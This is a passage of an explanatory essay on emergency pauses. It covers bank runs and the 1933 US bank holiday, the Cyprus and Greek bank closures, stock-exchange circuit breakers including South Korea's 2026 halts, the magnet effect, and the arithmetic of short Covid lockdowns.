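Real banks do not know how many people will need cash. If 35 do, the bank could pay them all and still give the others about $1.70 each. But it cannot tell 35 people in need from 25 in need and ten who are frightened, so if it stops paying after 25, some people may be unable to pay their rent. Diamond concludes that when the number varies enough, some suspensions will actually happen and will be unpopular, and depositors will want another form of protection. Deposit insurance provides it, and a government can credibly promise this insurance because it can raise taxes.

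The bank in the model is also sound, but real banks may not be. If its loans will eventually pay $1.20 per dollar instead of $2, a patient depositor gets only about $1.09 even if nobody panics, less than the $1.28 she could have by withdrawing early. Running is then sensible, and a suspension only determines who takes the loss. Depositors cannot see which kind of bank they have, so they may run on both. Closing every bank stops the run, but it will start again when the banks reopen unless someone has separated the sound banks from the unsound ones in a way that depositors believe.

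### Michigan's holiday

On 14 February 1933 Governor William Comstock closed every bank in Michigan to save one of them, the Union Guardian Trust Company of Detroit. Henry Ford, its largest depositor, and the Treasury had failed to agree on a rescue. According to *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber 2009), the state "holiday" caused the panic it was meant to prevent, because it confirmed the public's fear that the banks were unsafe.

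Ohio's governor announced on 17 February that there was no occasion for a bank holiday in his state. Indiana's governor promised the same a few days later, although a new state law let banks limit withdrawals to a tenth of one per cent of deposits. Maryland's governor said on 24 February that nothing justified the recent withdrawals, but he announced a holiday anyway. Currency held by the public rose from $5.47 billion on 8 February to $7.25 billion on 8 March, and almost all of the increase came after Michigan's closure. By the evening of 4 March every state had some kind of restriction, and the Associated Press listed banks as closed in 28 of them.

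The state holidays cut off all depositors without warning, whereas the bank in Diamond's example pays the people who need cash and then stops at a point everyone knows beforehand. This difference explains much of the harm the holidays did. Closing the banks in one state gave depositors in neighboring states a new reason to run. After Michigan closed its banks, an Ohio depositor who thought her state might do the same had good reason to withdraw at once, even from a bank she trusted.

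### Closing every bank at once

George Harrison, the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wanted a national closure to gain time. The law required his bank to hold gold worth 40 per cent of the notes it issued, and by 1 March withdrawals had taken its reserves below that limit. Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933* describes how the Federal Reserve Board was reluctantly considering a 30-day suspension of the rule. Harrison replied that a suspension would not stop the gold from leaving, whereas a national holiday would let the country calm down and give Congress time to pass new laws. He at first rejected a closure in New York alone, because his bank would still have to pay gold to foreigners and the rest of the country's banks could not function without New York's. By 3 March failures were mounting and President Herbert Hoover had still not acted, so Harrison accepted a New York closure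 as well.

Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March. At 1 a.m. on Monday 6 March he closed every bank in the country, with a proclamation based on drafts that officials had written for Hoover. He set the closure to end on Thursday 9 March, then extended it that day by three days.

The order went much further than a suspension of withdrawals, which banks had last used widely in 1907. According to Silber, nobody had ever before stopped the whole American payments system. For a week no bank could accept a deposit, make a loan or transfer money. Trade continued largely on credit, with shops extending more of it for household goods, and the railways promised not to leave travellers stranded. The Associated Press reported that people's main difficulty was cashing their pay cheques. Many took the closure with good humour, but it lasted only a week, a short time for shopkeepers to wait for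 payment.

Roosevelt's officials did not know whether they could safely reopen the banks. Francis Awalt, the acting comptroller of the currency, who supervised nationally chartered banks, later wrote that no one knew how the public would react. If people demanded their money and the banks did not have it, the reopening would fail. The Treasury printed $10 million of scrip, a paper substitute for cash, but Secretary William Woodin abandoned the idea because he feared people would not accept it at face value. On 9 March Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, which let the Federal Reserve issue notes against banks' ordinary assets and let the Treasury license banks to reopen and arrange new capital for weak ones.

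### Sorting the banks

On 8 March Awalt asked his 12 chief examiners to start dividing the national banks into three classes: sound banks that could open at once, weak ones that might open after reorganisation or with new capital, and insolvent ones that would stay closed. State officials did the same for most of the other banks. The examiners had no time for new inspections, so they relied on recent reports.

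The sorting also depended on how much help the government would give. Awalt first estimated that only about 2,500 national banks had enough money to reopen and meet every demand. Once the new law allowed the Federal Reserve to lend more freely, he raised the figure to about 5,300, although nothing about the banks had changed.

Banks in the 12 cities with a Federal Reserve Bank reopened on Monday 13 March, those in about 250 other cities the next day, and those elsewhere from Wednesday. By then, Jabaily reports, banks with 90 per cent of the country's banking resources were operating. Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023), in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, counted 16,790 commercial banks on 6 March. By the end of the month regulators had fully reopened 11,793 and allowed another 1,685 to operate with restrictions. In Massachusetts, customers of restricted banks could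 at first withdraw only $10, for food, fuel and medicine. About 4,000 banks never reopened or needed substantial new capital before they could.

Regulators sorted the banks only roughly. Jesse Jones, who ran the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the federal agency that put capital into banks, admitted that they had let a great many unsound banks reopen. Some closed again within weeks. Jaremski and colleagues tried to predict the regulators' choices from each bank's accounts and location. Their models were right about 76 per cent of the time, while guessing that every bank would reopen in March would have been right 69 per cent of the time. Some of the models' errors probably arose because regulators knew things that the published accounts did not show. The Harriman National Bank in New York looked strong on paper, but regulators kept it closed, and a court convicted its president of bank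 fraud the following year. Politics may also have played a part, since regulators reopened fewer banks in counties that had swung towards Roosevelt in 1932.

### Why the money came back

When the banks reopened, customers queued to put money in. The public had withdrawn an extra $1.78 billion in cash in the four weeks to 8 March, and it returned $1.18 billion, or two-thirds, by the end of the month. Its cash holdings did not fall to their early February level until June. When the New York Stock Exchange reopened on 15 March, the Dow Jones index closed 15 per cent above its level of 3 March.

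Many people at the time credited Roosevelt's radio talk of 12 March, in which he told listeners that their money was safer in a reopened bank than under the mattress. The talk was clear and calm, but anyone who understood banking knew that officials could not have inspected thousands of banks in a week. The historian Frederick Lewis Allen thought people might have panicked again if they had realised this.

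Silber argues that informed people believed Roosevelt because the government had in effect guaranteed every deposit in the reopened banks. The Federal Reserve could now give these banks as much cash as they needed. Some of its regional banks might have refused to lend for fear of losses, so on 11 March Woodin sent Harrison a telegram in which Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover any losses. The public did not know about the telegram, but the *New York Times* reported that day that some officials saw a deposit guarantee in the new law, and two days later that some bankers thought the government had guaranteed the deposits "not officially but morally".

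Jaremski and colleagues doubt that people relied on a guarantee for every reopened bank. Roosevelt had told reporters on 8 March that he opposed any general guarantee, and formal deposit insurance did not begin until January 1934. The researchers compared banks that fully reopened in March with those that did so between April and July. By the summer, the early group had about 15 per cent more assets than the late group, after allowing for local conditions. Deposits fell less over the year at the riskiest-looking early banks than at the safest-looking late ones. Among national banks, the gap in assets lasted until at least 1940. The researchers argue that it should have closed quickly if people had relied on a guarantee. They conclude that depositors treated the date of reopening as the regulators' judgement of each bank.

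These results are good evidence of which banks people chose, but weaker evidence of why they brought so much cash back. Most of the money returned in the two weeks after 13 March, when nearly all the open banks were early reopeners and a guarantee would have covered them equally. The two explanations could both be right, since the guarantee may have persuaded people to return their cash while the reopening dates influenced which banks they chose.

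Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2021), in *The Logic and Legitimacy of Bank Supervision*, emphasise the banks that stayed shut. Supervisors had identified troubled banks well before March 1933 but lacked the power to close them. Once they could, Roosevelt's claim that the open banks were sound became believable. On this account, officials learned little during the week, but used it to get new powers and money and to tell the public which banks they judged sound.

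Some economists think the closure mattered much less. Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore credited the recovery in share prices to the fall in the dollar's value later that spring, and described the markets as quiet in the first month. Silber replied that they had ignored the jump on 15 March. But that jump is only just statistically significant in his test once it allows for the days without trading. Newspapers also credited the jump to cuts in federal spending that Roosevelt was pushing through Congress. The returning cash is better evidence than the share prices that the closure mattered, but people may have returned some of the gold out of fear, because newspapers were reporting on 9 March that the government would identify hoarders.

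### What Americans lost

On 12 April 1933, 4,215 US banks were still closed. They held nearly $4 billion in deposits, more than twice the cash that people had hoarded during the panic. Although the bank holiday lasted a week, many depositors could not withdraw their money for months.

The staged reopening also harmed sound banks that had to wait. Roosevelt told listeners that a bank opening on a later day had the same status as one opening first, but depositors did not believe him. According to the abstract of a later version of the study by Jaremski and colleagues, deposits grew faster at early banks than at comparable or stronger banks that opened even a few days later. Counties where more banks reopened in March still had more deposits in the early 1950s. The researchers found no measurable effect on how quickly local economies recovered, as measured by retail sales, wholesale trade, manufacturing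 or the number of people filing tax returns.

The restrictions on gold also lasted long after the bank holiday. The proclamation of 6 March barred banks from paying out gold, and the following month Roosevelt ordered people to hand in most of the gold they held. Americans could not freely own gold bullion again until the end of 1974, three years after President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold.

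### Cyprus: deciding who would pay

Cyprus had fewer choices because it used the euro. Its government could close the banks but could not print money to reopen them. The European Central Bank (ECB) decided how much emergency cash the banks could have, and the other eurozone governments and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) decided on a rescue loan.

On Saturday 16 March 2013 the eurozone's finance ministers announced a loan to Cyprus of up to €10 billion. In return, Cyprus was to tax every bank deposit, including those under €100,000, which deposit insurance was supposed to protect. The banks were closed for the weekend and Monday was a public holiday. The government then kept them shut because depositors now had a strong reason to withdraw their money. Cash machines still paid out limited sums.

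Parliament rejected the tax on 19 March without a single vote in favour. The ECB said that it would stop emergency lending after 25 March unless Cyprus agreed on a rescue, which gave the closure a deadline that the Cypriot government had not chosen. Early that day the two sides settled on a different plan that spared deposits up to €100,000 and put the losses on larger ones at the two biggest banks. Cyprus Profile (2015) reports that depositors at the second-largest, Laiki, lost everything above €100,000, and that Bank of Cyprus turned almost half of its depositors' money into shares. (The conversion applied only to sums above €100,000.)

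The 12-day closure therefore changed the outcome considerably. Had the banks opened on the first Tuesday under the original plan, small savers would have paid for part of the rescue, and there would probably have been a run. But the plan had shown depositors that governments were willing to take insured savings, and nobody offered to guarantee the larger deposits that remained.

Cyprus's banks reopened on 28 March 2013 with a limit of €300 a day on cash withdrawals and tight limits on payments abroad. These were the eurozone's first capital controls, meaning restrictions on moving money out of a country or its banks. The government removed them in stages. According to the German broadcaster DW, the government ended the daily cash limit after merging the co-operative banks, a network of small lenders that had received bailout money. The merger was one of the conditions for easing the controls.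 According to Naharnet's *Cyprus to Lift Last Capital Controls*, the last domestic restrictions ended in May 2014. EUobserver reported that the last limits on money going abroad ended on 6 April 2015. These had been €20,000 a month for individuals' transfers and €10,000 a trip for travellers.

An article on the economics site VoxEU found no sign of major outflows in the months after the controls ended, although about half of all bank loans were still non-performing, meaning that borrowers had fallen behind or stopped paying. The controls could therefore end before the banks were healthy. Depositors probably needed only to believe that the government and its lenders would not impose further losses.

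### Greece: closed during a negotiation

In the months before Greece's banks closed, between November 2014 and June 2015, households and firms withdrew about a quarter of their deposits while a new government argued with its lenders over the terms of its rescue loans. The ECB replaced the withdrawn money with emergency loans. On 27 June 2015, after Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras called a referendum on the lenders' terms, the other eurozone governments refused to extend the existing programme. The next day the ECB stopped raising its limit on emergency lending.

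The banks stayed shut from Monday 29 June. Greeks could withdraw €60 a day from cash machines and could not send money abroad without permission. On 30 June the government missed a payment of about €1.5 billion to the IMF, and the rescue programme expired. On 5 July 61 per cent of voters rejected the lenders' terms.

Eight days later Tsipras accepted conditions at least as strict, in return for talks on a third loan of up to €86 billion. Parliament passed the first measures, the ECB raised its lending limit slightly, and the banks reopened on 20 July. A weekly cash limit of €420 replaced the daily one, so people no longer had to queue every day.

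The government used the three weeks to hold a vote and negotiate a loan, and did not separate sound banks from unsound ones. Waiting also weakened its bargaining position, because the closure hurt Greek firms and pensioners far more than it hurt the lenders. Tsipras had hoped that a "no" vote would help him in the talks, but each day without working banks made it harder to keep refusing the lenders' terms. It is still hard to call the closure itself a mistake. Without more emergency cash, the banks would have run out of money within days, and the realistic alternative was probably a return to the drachma, which would have been far harder to reverse. The closure preserved the option of keeping the euro, which most Greeks wanted.

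The ECB did not publish its examination of the four largest banks until the end of October. The examination found that they would need €14.4 billion in new capital if conditions worsened. Investors and the rescue fund supplied the money by the end of the year. Greece did not remove its last controls on sending money abroad until 1 September 2019, more than four years after it imposed them.

### Reopening the banks and lifting the controls

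| | United States, 1933 | Cyprus, 2013 | Greece, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks closed | 6 to 13 March | 16 to 28 March | 29 June to 20 July |
| Decided during the closure | Which banks were fit to open, and how to supply them with cash | Which depositors would bear the losses | The terms of a new loan |
| Cash limit on reopening | None at fully licensed banks, except for suspected hoarding | €300 a day | €420 a week |
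| Last controls on moving money lifted | Gold rules lasted until 1974 | April 2015 | September 2019 |

In 1933 the US government closed the banks, chose which ones could reopen and promised to cover the Federal Reserve's losses. Neither Cyprus nor Greece could do all of this alone, so their closures had to last until other governments and the ECB agreed to pay. If a government cannot supply or borrow the money, a closure mainly gives it time to ask others for help.

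Controls that remain after the banks reopen also create problems. Silber remarks that the American rule against withdrawals for hoarding was more likely to make people think the banks were unsafe than to reassure them. A daily cash limit has the same effect for as long as it lasts. It also holds back withdrawals that people would otherwise have made, so officials cannot know how much money will leave when they lift it. The longer they wait, the more firms open accounts abroad and the more households get used to keeping cash at home.

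The three cases cannot show how strong this effect is, because the countries with the weakest banks and the least outside support also kept their controls longest. Cyprus lifted its controls without trouble, which might mean that the government had waited long enough, or that it could safely have lifted them a year earlier.

Cyprus found a way to reduce the uncertainty. Its restrictions applied only to deposits that existed when the crisis broke, and people could freely move any money they deposited later, according to Neocleous' *Lifting of all remaining currency controls* (2015), a note by a Cypriot law firm. Greece adopted a similar rule for new cash deposits in 2016. The exemption gave people a reason to bring money back while old deposits were still restricted, and officials could see whether they did so before lifting the remaining controls.

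## Trading halts on stock exchanges

In the United States, South Korea and many other countries, stock trading stops automatically when a share index has fallen by a set percentage since the previous day's close. Traders call this mechanism a circuit breaker. It is a trigger rule, meaning a rule fixed in advance that starts a pause without a fresh decision. The pause also ends automatically after a set time. Stock exchanges have thus mostly removed the need for someone to choose when to stop trading and defend that choice, as governors had to when they closed their states' banks in 1933.

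### The crash of October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent on the worst day of the 1929 crash. President Ronald Reagan appointed a commission under the investment banker Nicholas Brady, which delivered its report, known as the Brady report, the following January (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988).

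By its account, bad news about trade and taxes started the fall, and a selling method called portfolio insurance made it much worse. Funds that used the method followed formulas that required them to sell as prices fell, so each fall produced more selling. Other investors saw this coming and sold first. On 19 October three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares and, through futures (contracts to trade the index at a later date), the equivalent of another $2.8 billion. Only about 3 per cent of American shares changed hands in the four trading days to 19 October, but the total value of shares fell by about $1 trillion. Much like bank depositors who expect to withdraw their money on demand, each fund had assumed that it could sell a large amount quickly, which was true only if the others did not try at the same time.

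On the Tuesday, the danger spread to payments. Some clearing houses, which collect what buyers and sellers owe each other, paid late. Rumours that a clearing house or a big firm might fail made lenders reluctant to lend to anyone, until the Federal Reserve provided cash and reassurance.

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms gave three reasons for planned halts. A halt gives firms time to settle their debts and confirm that everyone is solvent. It also lets the exchange publish how far sell orders outnumber buy orders, which may attract bargain hunters. Finally, a publicly known rule makes it harder for funds to believe they can sell huge amounts in an hour, so fewer will rely on doing so. This last benefit doesn't depend on a halt ever happening, just as the bank in Diamond's model never has to turn anyone away once it has announced its limit.

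Brady's commission accepted that halts trap investors who want to sell and interfere with hedging, but argued that trading had stopped anyway in October 1987. The New York exchange's order system had clogged, telephone lines had jammed, and some dealers had not responded to customers. The commission preferred planned halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure." It also wanted shares, options and futures to stop trading together. When the order system failed, traders who normally bought futures and sold shares could no longer do so, and the futures market lost buyers when they were badly needed. Futures prices then dropped below share prices and pulled them down further.

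Some people in the industry were less keen. John Phelan, head of the New York Stock Exchange, agreed with much of the report but did not endorse new circuit breakers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exchange Head Backs Panel’s Crash Analysis*. In testimony on the crash, Gould (1988) warned that narrow limits and frequent shutdowns would defeat their own purpose.

### Setting the trigger

The first American rule on trading halts, introduced in 1988, stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400. Those were falls of 12 and 19 per cent when the rule began, but as share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges had raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points by 27 October 1997, when the rule first halted trading, but that halt still came after a fall of only 4.54 per cent.

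The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the American exchanges and their industry advisers, describes that afternoon. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. and resumed at 3:06. The Dow then lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, which set off the second trigger and closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, later found that the Dow had fallen as far as the first trigger on 11 earlier days since 1945, and saw little sign that buyers had run out. Many in the industry thought that the triggers were too low and too close together, and that fear of an early close may have added to the selling after the first halt.

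In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage triggers and set them high, at falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. On 6 May 2010, in the flash crash, the Dow dropped about 9 per cent and rebounded within minutes without causing a halt. The present rule, which dates from 2012, has lower triggers and uses the S&P 500, a broader index of large American companies.

| Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | If it happens before 3:25 p.m. | If it happens later |
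|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The 7 and 13 per cent halts can each happen only once a day. Share and options trading stops nationwide, but on most exchanges investors can still place and cancel orders. The exchange where a company has its main listing then holds an auction to set a reopening price. Since October 2020, index futures have resumed trading five minutes before shares, to give investors an idea of where prices are heading.

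### March 2020

The 2012 rule first stopped trading during the Covid-19 panic, and did so four times in eight trading days. The percentages below are changes in the S&P 500 from the previous close.

| Date | Halt began | Day's low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

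On 16 March the index fell 7 per cent within one second of the market opening, triggering a halt before most of its stocks had begun trading. The Federal Reserve had cut interest rates to nearly zero the day before. Prices recovered somewhat after the halt, but dropped again in the last 35 minutes of trading, after President Donald Trump said that the virus might not be under control until July or August.

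The exchanges' review concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading promptly, and every company in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Second-by-second movements in quoted prices died down soon after trading resumed. But the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had to stop futures trading by hand after hearing about the halt on a conference call, and about 4,400 contracts changed hands in the minute or so that this took. The options exchanges cancelled some 5,000 trades that reached them too late.

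The mechanical findings are convincing, but the evidence that the halts calmed the market is weaker. Three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening. The MWCB Working Group notes that the first 15 minutes are often the most volatile of the day, so prices would probably have settled somewhat without a halt. The halt on 18 March is more informative because it came at midday. Prices fell further after it and then recovered almost half the day's loss by the close, but no one can say what they would have done if trading had continued.

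The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade group, also studied the four halts, using detailed trading records. In *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, it reported that, on average, share prices stabilised and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. However, Investment Executive reported that the study also found wider gaps between buying and selling prices, which make trading more expensive. Like the exchanges' review, the study came from the industry that runs the halts.

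Hui Chen, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked in an MIT Sloan article whether the market had needed so many pauses during a shock that had changed the economic outlook. The halts gave firms time to process orders and check their positions, but 15 minutes was too short to learn much about the virus. The decisions that moved prices most, such as the Federal Reserve's lending programme on 17 March, came during trading or overnight.

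### Hong Kong and China

Hong Kong's exchange had no rule that triggered trading halts in 1987. After the Hang Seng index fell 11 per cent on 19 October, the exchange's leaders closed it for the rest of the week, citing panic and a backlog of unsettled trades. The futures market closed too. Many people who had bet on rising prices could not pay their losses, and the company that guaranteed futures contracts did not have enough money to cover them. Over the weekend the government and the banks arranged a HK$2 billion rescue. When the exchange reopened on Monday 26 October, the index fell by about a third in one day.

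The closure bought useful time for the rescue. But New York and London stayed open, so for four trading days Hong Kong's investors could watch prices elsewhere and could not sell at home. Anyone who needed cash had a strong reason to sell as soon as the exchange reopened. The closure may not have caused much of the total loss, though, since Australia's market stayed open and fell by about two-fifths over the month, not much less than Hong Kong's. The closure did longer-lasting harm to the exchange's reputation, because its leaders had chosen to lock investors in and critics suspected them of protecting brokers.

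China's rule for halting trading across its stock market lasted four trading days. It took effect on Monday 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. A fall of 5 per cent in the CSI 300, an index of large companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds that Monday and again on Thursday 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. On the Thursday, the index fell from the first threshold to the second within a couple of minutes of trading resuming. The regulator withdrew the rule that evening.

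The Chinese rule had the same weakness as the American rule of 1997. Its triggers were low and close together, and the higher one ended trading for the day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a study of the two days, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to higher volatility. The fall itself had other causes, including worries about China's currency and economy.

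### The magnet effect

On those two days Chinese investors seem to have hurried to sell before the market closed. Economists call this the magnet effect. Investors who expect a halt sell early, and their selling makes the halt more likely. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994 with a model in which some traders can choose when to trade. The prospect of a halt leads them to trade too early, which makes prices more volatile and raises the chance of reaching the trigger.

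An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a fund wants to sell some shares today and expects to get a price 0.5 per cent better if it waits an hour for the rush to pass. If a halt comes first, it will be unable to sell and expects to lose 4 per cent. Let p be the probability of a halt within the hour. Waiting is worth

0.5(1 − p) − 4p = 0.5 − 4.5p,

which is positive only while p is below about 0.11. When the index is far from the trigger and p is 0.02, the fund waits. When the index is close and p is 0.25, waiting loses 0.6 per cent on average, so the fund sells at once. Its sale pushes the index closer to the trigger and raises p for everyone else. Without the rule there would be no halt to fear, and the fund would have waited.

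*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) describes a related effect that doesn't depend on impatience. In its model, investors disagree about what shares are worth, and the optimists borrow to buy more. Investors with debts cannot risk being unable to sell while prices fall, so they must cut their borrowing before a halt. As the trigger approaches, the price therefore depends increasingly on the pessimists. A circuit breaker tends to lower share prices, increase their volatility and make the market more likely to reach the trigger.

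The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), adds that trading volume jumps near the trigger and reports data that support the model's predictions. But according to the abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of their trading spreads risk and how much is irrational speculation, which a halt usefully interrupts.

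Evidence from actual markets is mixed. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined shares that had their own daily price limits. During a market collapse, a few of these shares rose to their upper limits, and the pull of the limit on their prices strengthened when a market-wide halt became more likely. By one measure, the pull was six times as strong once the index came within 3 per cent of the trigger. This suggests that traders act on the prospect of a halt, but the sample was small and the shares were rising, so it is weak evidence about panic selling.

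For the United States, the MWCB Working Group argued that there was no magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent. The S&P 500 fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March 2020 and as much as 12.2 per cent on 16 March, turning back before the next trigger each time. On the other three days with halts it kept falling after trading resumed, which the group took to mean that prices were heading for a level unconnected with 7 per cent. That is a fair reason to think that the rule did not cause those falls, but it doesn't show whether prices moved faster as they approached 7 per cent, as the theory predicts. When a halt comes one second after the opening, there is also almost no earlier trading to study.

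The World Federation of Exchanges studied trading in the run-up to the halts more directly, using shares near the cut-off for membership of the S&P 500. Global Trading reported its finding that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts rather than rushing to sell. The study covered only four halts in a fortnight, and before three of them index futures had already fallen to their limit overnight, which gave traders time to prepare. Still, the difference from China fits the example. A 15-minute halt harms a trapped seller far less than a closure until the next day, so sellers have less reason to hurry.

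### South Korea in 2026

South Korea has recently used the rule far more than the United States has. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), a fall of 8 or 15 per cent in the KOSPI, the main share index, stops trading for 20 minutes, and a 10-minute auction follows. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. A milder measure, the "sidecar", stops automated sell orders for five minutes when index futures fall sharply.

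The exchange halted KOSPI trading for the sixth time in 2026 on 7 July. India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026) reported that this was the twelfth such halt ever, so there had been as many in about six months as in all the years before. More followed on 13, 28 and 29 July, 15 October and 6 November. News outlets disagree over whether the November halt was the tenth or the eleventh of the year. It was probably the eleventh, because the news agency Yonhap, which counted ten, left out the halt on 28 July. Yonhap numbered the 13 July halt the seventh in The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), and numbered the 29 July halt the eighth, also in The Korea Times.

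One reason for the high number is that two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, make up more than half of the index. International Business Times' *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker* (2026) reports that the halt on 6 November began at 9:03 a.m., two minutes after the opening, when investors feared that the results of the American midterm elections would slow spending on AI data centres. SK Hynix lost more than 10 per cent. The index fell 8.7 per cent at its lowest and closed 6.0 per cent down. finanzen.at's *The S&P 500 Just Fell More Than 4% in a Day* (2026) reports that the same fears had cut the S&P 500 by 4.36 per cent the day before. That fall was well short of the American trigger.

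The recovery after the halt could mean that the 20 minutes helped, but officials also held an emergency meeting that day and announced that brokers could relax a rule on loans to investors for three months. The rule requires borrowers to hold shares and other collateral worth at least 140 per cent of their loan, and a broker can sell the shares of anyone who falls short. Falling prices therefore force sales, which push prices down further. A halt delays these sales without reducing what the investors owe. Relaxing the rule may not help much. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Regulators ease margin loan rules as Kospi slide raises forced-selling fears* reports that when regulators did the same in 2022, forced sales at ten large brokers averaged 17.89 billion won a day two months later, against 17.87 billion before.

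The KOSPI closed at 4,869.96 on 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *KOSPI rout fuels calls for bolder stabilization measures* (2026). It had closed above 8,000 on 6 July, so it had lost about 40 per cent in four and a half months despite six halts. Investors had been reconsidering how much the AI boom was worth, and a 20-minute pause could not resolve that question.

### What a trigger rule gains and loses

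Automatic halts are faster than decisions made during a crisis. On 16 March 2020 trading stopped one second after the opening, before any committee could have met. Nobody had to argue about who had the power to stop trading, either. In March 1933, by contrast, Harrison waited days for a president to act while gold left his bank.

An automatic halt tells investors nothing new. When Michigan's governor closed the state's banks, depositors in other states took it as a sign that officials knew something alarming. An American trading halt means only that the index has fallen 7 per cent, which anyone can see. The exchanges also announce when trading will resume, and on 18 March 2020 the New York exchange's notice gave the time to the second. Hong Kong's investors were given a date in 1987 too, but they had to wonder why the exchange's leaders had chosen it.

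Because the rule is predictable, traders can plan around it, as Chinese investors did. Regulators could make this harder by keeping the trigger secret, but then a halt would again look like somebody's decision. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* uses a mathematical model to suggest that a halt would pull prices toward its trigger less strongly if it depended on how volatile prices are rather than how far they have fallen.

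A trigger rule also works the same way whatever caused the fall. The flash crash of 2010 was mostly a breakdown in trading, and a short halt might have been ideal, but the Dow did not quite reach the trigger. In March 2020 and in South Korea, the falls were largely responses to news, so halts could make them more orderly but could not end them. A threshold that marks an emergency one year may mark an ordinary bad day ten years later, and capability thresholds for AI models would have the same problem. The American exchanges did not settle on their present triggers until 2012, after one set proved too low and the next too high.

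The S&P 500 has never fallen 20 per cent in a day under the present rule, so the trigger at that level is untested. It would close the American market until the next day. Sellers would have much more to fear from that than from a 15-minute halt, so the magnet effect should be strongest near this trigger. The MWCB Working Group drew no conclusion about how traders would behave as the market approached it.

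## Short lockdowns in the Covid-19 pandemic

In 2020 Singapore's government and British scientists called a short lockdown a "circuit breaker", the name traders use for an automatic halt in trading. The comparison only partly fits, because sellers return from a 15-minute halt with the same shares to sell, whereas a country has fewer infected people after two weeks at home. A lockdown also does far more harm, because it closes shops and schools and keeps families apart.

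### What two weeks can buy

An epidemic grows when each infected person infects more than one other on average. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, or R. A lockdown reduces contact between people, and if R falls below 1, infections decline.

Suppose new cases double every 14 days without a lockdown and halve every 14 days during one. A region with 1,000 new cases a day will have 2,000 a day after 14 days if it does nothing, or 500 if it locks down. If it then reopens and growth resumes, cases will take 14 days to return to 1,000 a day and another 14 to reach 2,000. The 14-day lockdown therefore delays the rise to 2,000 cases a day by 28 days.

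In general, if a lockdown lasts L days, and cases double every D days without it and halve every H days during it, the delay in days is

L × (1 + D/H).

The first part is the growth that did not happen during the lockdown. The second is the time cases then take to climb back to where they were when it began. For a lockdown of 14 days:

| Cases double every | Cases halve every | Cases at the end, compared with no lockdown | Delay |
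|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 14 days | 35% | 42 days |
| 14 days | 14 days | 25% | 28 days |
| 14 days | 28 days | 35% | 21 days |
| 7 days | 14 days | 13% | 21 days |
| 7 days | 28 days | 18% | about 18 days |

When an epidemic grows quickly, a lockdown prevents a larger share of cases but gains less time, because cases climb back sooner. The 28-day estimate comes from the UK Government's *Summary of the effectiveness and harms of different non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2020), a paper by its scientific advisers, which states that faster growth means more time gained. On this arithmetic, faster growth increases the infections avoided but not the days gained.

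Matt Keeling and colleagues reached the same result in October 2020 with a detailed model of the British epidemic. They studied "precautionary breaks", which are strict lockdowns of fixed length, announced in advance so that firms and schools can prepare. The breaks gained the most time when growth was slow, but even when it was fast they could slow the epidemic enough to give contact tracers a chance to regain control. The researchers estimated that the epidemic was doubling every three or four days in the early spring of 2020 and later shrank by about 6 per cent a day under lockdown. At those rates, a two-week lockdown would have gained only about 18 days.

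Cases may also grow faster after a lockdown than before it. Suppose they double every 7 days once the region reopens, instead of every 14. If the cause is a new variant or colder weather, growth would have sped up without the lockdown too. The region still has a quarter of the cases it would otherwise have had, but they quadruple in 14 days, so the lockdown has gained 14 days instead of 28. If the cause is instead people making up for the parties and visits they missed during the lockdown, cases without a lockdown would have kept doubling every 14 days. The region would then reach the same number of cases 28 days after reopening, and the gain would be gone. People may also rush to shop and socialise just before a lockdown begins, as *Temporary “Circuit Breaker” Lockdowns Could Effectively Delay a COVID-19 Second Wave* points out.

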